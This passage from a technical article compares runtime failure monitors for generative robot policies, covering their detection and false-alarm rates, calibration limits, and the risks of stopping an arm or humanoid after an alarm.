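Enforcing the limits lowered the success rate from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops is statistically significant, but ACT was tested on only 50 episodes per condition, so its true drop could be more than 20 percentage points.

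All the episodes were simulated, and the AUROC scores come from small samples. For reversals with Diffusion Policy, the uncertainty range is 0.69 to 0.88. ACT also had a different task, with 14 joints instead of two dimensions, so any difference in its scores could come from the architecture, the task or both. Gupta calculated each statistic over a whole episode, so some of the reversals may have come after the task was already lost, and the scores don't show how early a warning would come.

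### How five monitors work

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that runs two checks in parallel. The consistency check samples many possible action chunks at each prediction and compares them with the previous prediction's samples over the future steps that both cover. It compares whole sets because two single chunks may differ by chance when there are two good routes. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the usual level for successful runs. The progress check gives a vision-language model the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks it whether the robot is failing.

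The two checks complement each other. In simulated tests where the policy mostly failed without erratic motion, the consistency check detected 44% of failures, and the two together detected 93%. In a real chair-pushing test, a mobile robot failed in ten of 20 runs. The consistency check detected eight of these failures, the progress check nine, and the two together all ten. GPT-4o, the 2024 model behind the progress check, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be fast enough for a stalled robot but not for an imminent collision.

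*SAFE* (2025) presents a monitor that uses the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before they become an action. A small network, trained on runs that people labeled as successes or failures, converts these features into a failure score. On simulated tasks not in its training data, the monitor's average AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Calculating the score takes less than a millisecond.

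SAFE can detect when a policy continues with an empty gripper. In simulation, it raised an alarm when policies missed an object and went on to the placing motion. On a real arm, it raised one after an object had slipped out. However, it must be trained on failures. The real-robot tests used 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, which is practical for missed grasps but not for errors that break the arm.

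Römer, Kobras and colleagues introduced FIPER in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. It needs data only from successful runs, and it raises an alarm if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's possible actions are also widely scattered. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER trains a network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs diverge when the robot meets something new. FIPER measures scatter with an entropy score, which stays low if the sampled actions form a few clear groups, such as one to the left of a bottle and one to the right.

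FIPER adds up its scores over a recent window instead of the whole run. Römer and colleagues found that totals over the whole run, which Sentinel uses, identify failures mainly because failed runs last longer, so the alarms come late.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed to barely slow the policy. It raises an alarm if either of two scores is high. The first measures how far the policy's internal features are from those in the training data, relative to their normal spread. The second measures how much each new action chunk disagrees with the previous one, relative to the speed of the motion. The monitor needs no extra action samples, so it adds only 1.3% to 2.2% to the time per prediction.

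Seligmann and colleagues tested the monitor on six real tasks with two VLAs. They scored how well it caught failures while avoiding false alarms, with 1.0 being perfect, and the results ranged from 0.63 to 1.00. Chunk disagreement alone averaged 0.89 across the twelve combinations of task and policy, slightly more than the full monitor's 0.86. Disagreement worked well when the robot moved jerkily. The feature score often gave earlier warnings and was better at detecting policies that kept retrying an action or fell back on a default motion.

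TAIL-Safe, the system that Ahmed and Begum tested on candy picking, combines monitoring with enforcement. At each step it scores whether the target is in view, whether it looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A learned function Q then estimates the worst score still to come in the run:

Q now = the smaller of (score now) and (γ × Q at the next step)

where γ is a discount factor. As long as Q is positive, the policy's command passes unchanged. If Q is negative, the software shifts the command in small steps in the direction that raises Q, and gives up after ten attempts. Ahmed and Begum trained the system on about 500 runs in a simulator built from 100 photographs, so the failures damaged nothing.

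Policies that mostly failed without TAIL-Safe succeeded with it in all 50 real trials on each of two tasks. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate on each task could still be as high as 6%. The result also applies only to the small object shifts and turns covered in training.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that detecting an unsafe state is easier than correcting it. A learned barrier function identified unsafe states with an AUROC of 0.987, almost as good as TAIL-Safe's. But its corrections worked only 6.9% of the time, because its output hardly changed with the action and so didn't show which way to correct it.

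### Detection rates and warning time

The table shows results for the three monitors with published rates at a fixed alarm threshold. The FIPER figures are averages over five simulated and real tasks.

| Monitor | Detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, pushing a chair | 10 of 10 failed runs | 1 of 10 successful runs | 9.6 s into the run |
| FIPER, sensitive threshold | 92% of failed runs | 35% of successful runs | 30% of the maximum run length |
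| FIPER, stricter threshold | 72% of failed runs | 16% of successful runs | 47% of the maximum run length |
| TAIL-Safe, picking candy | 99.2% of unsafe steps | 1.6% of safe steps | 0.41 s before failure |

TAIL-Safe's rates are per step, so they look better than they would per run. If 1.6% of safe steps trigger an alarm, a successful run of 78 steps has 1.2 false alarms on average. This is tolerable for TAIL-Safe because an alarm only adjusts the next command.

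Only TAIL-Safe's figure, 0.41 seconds, measures the time left before a failure. A joint moving at 1 rad/s that can brake at 10 rad/s² stops in 0.1 seconds, so 0.41 seconds is enough for an automatic response but hardly enough for a person to take over. Agia and colleagues say Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

False-alarm rates can exceed the limit set by calibration. FIPER's stricter threshold has a mathematical limit on the false-alarm rate. That limit averaged 5.5% across the test settings, but the measured rate was 16%. The limit applies to successful runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs, but the tests also included successful runs with altered objects or positions. FIPER's sensitive threshold has no such limit.

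Small calibration sets also weaken the guarantee on false alarms. After n successful runs, the chance that another run of the same kind has the highest score so far is 1/(n + 1). Sentinel's chair test used ten calibration runs, so even a threshold set at their highest score would guarantee only a false-alarm rate of at most about 9%. Guaranteeing a rate of at most one in 1,000 would take 999 successful calibration runs.

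A monitor's performance also varies between tasks and policies. When Römer and colleagues retested Sentinel's consistency check, it was 88% accurate on a chair-pushing task but 48% accurate on a block-sorting task, where guessing gives 50%. *SAFE* also found the check no better than chance in simulated tests of π0 with ten action samples per prediction.

### False alarms when failures are rare

In these tests, a large share of the runs failed, often because the researchers had changed the conditions to cause failures. A working robot may fail only once in 1,000 tasks. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful tasks. In 100,000 tasks there are then

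100 failures × 95% = 95 correct alarms

99,900 successes × 5% = 4,995 false alarms

About one alarm in 54 is correct. A robot that repeats a one-minute task for an eight-hour shift would have 24 false alarms per shift and one correct alarm about every two shifts. At the rates for FIPER's sensitive threshold, about one alarm in 380 would be correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 3,000 successful runs without an alarm to confirm that rate.

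Requiring a second monitor to agree would help if the two made their mistakes independently. If each detected 95% of failures and had a 5% false alarm rate, about one in four of the alarms they agreed on would be correct, and they would still agree on 90% of failures. But two monitors that use the same camera images probably tend to be wrong at the same time, so the benefit would be smaller.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on the response. If the robot pauses for five seconds each time, 24 false alarms take up two minutes per shift. If a person has to spend two minutes checking each one, they take up 48 minutes, and that person may stop taking the alarms seriously.

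*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) shows that a high AUROC does not guarantee few warnings. Mahato and Ren ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks with part of the camera image covered, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. In failed runs, the classifier separated the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. They then set a warning threshold on runs with normal images, and the classifier gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on those same runs.

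Some of these warnings may have been correct, because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 episodes even with normal images. The AUROC is probably too high, since the training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions. It fell to 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead of partly covered. A monitor that checks every step can also give a false warning at any of hundreds of steps per episode, so even a low rate per step can produce false warnings in many episodes.

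### What each method can detect

The table combines the test results with what each method measures.

| Method | One-step spike | Stall | Smooth but wrong motion | Contact out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping and speed limits | If it exceeds a limit | No | No | No |
| Barrier filter | Only toward a mapped obstacle | No | Only toward a mapped obstacle | Only if the obstacle is on the map |
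| Chunk consistency | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the policy becomes erratic |
| Internal features | Untested | Sometimes | Sometimes | Untested |
| Video check | Too slow | Yes | If the mistake is visible | No |

Chunk-consistency monitors are poorly suited to catching spikes in time because they respond to repeated disagreement. In VLA-FAIL, each new value makes up a tenth of the smoothed score. If the normal score is 1 and the alarm threshold is 2, a single disagreement has to reach 11 to trigger an alarm. By the time a monitor has registered several smaller disagreements, the arm has already twitched, whereas a speed limit acts on the first command.

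Smooth but wrong motion is hard to detect from the actions alone. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a policy and used disagreement between them as a warning signal, but its AUROC was only 0.525, where 0.5 is chance level, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that stops without hesitation or ignores its instruction. Checking the scene and the task is more likely to catch such errors.

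None of the five monitors used force readings in these tests. If the robot's elbow presses against a cupboard outside the camera's view, the images and the planned motion may both look normal. A limit on joint torque or motor current addresses this hazard directly, and so does a compliant controller underneath the policy.

### When stopping is unsafe

A correct alarm helps only if the response is safe, and a controller can stop an arm in several ways. If it holds the last target, an arm pressing on a shelf with 50 N keeps pressing with 50 N. Moving the target back to the arm's measured position removes most of that force. If the controller cuts the power instead, an arm without brakes drops, and some grippers lose their hold.

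A sudden stop can also make a gripper drop its load. In the earlier friction example, two fingers each press on a 0.3 kg bottle with 4 newtons, and this grip can withstand an upward acceleration of about 0.9 m/s². If the arm is lowering the bottle at 0.5 m/s, it needs about 0.6 seconds and 15 cm to stop without a slip. Stopping within 0.1 seconds requires 5 m/s², so the bottle slides out. Even a gentle stop is wrong if the robot is pouring hot water, because the water keeps flowing.

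A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. For a simplified walking robot, the point where it must place its foot to come to rest lies ahead of its center of mass by

distance = speed × √(height of the center of mass / g)

At 1 m/s, with the center of mass 0.8 m above the ground, the distance is 29 cm. If the supporting foot reaches only 15 cm ahead, freezing the joints makes the robot fall forward. To stay upright, it has to take at least one more step, using a controller that still works after the fault that triggered the alarm. If the policy that failed also keeps the robot balanced, switching it off removes the balance control.

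Mahato and Ren suggest that a monitor could hand control to a separate, previously validated stopping policy. They did not test such a policy, and they note that aborting or repeating an action neither diagnoses the problem nor completes the task. Of the five monitors described above, only TAIL-Safe was tested for what happened after an alarm, and only on a fixed arm picking up candy.
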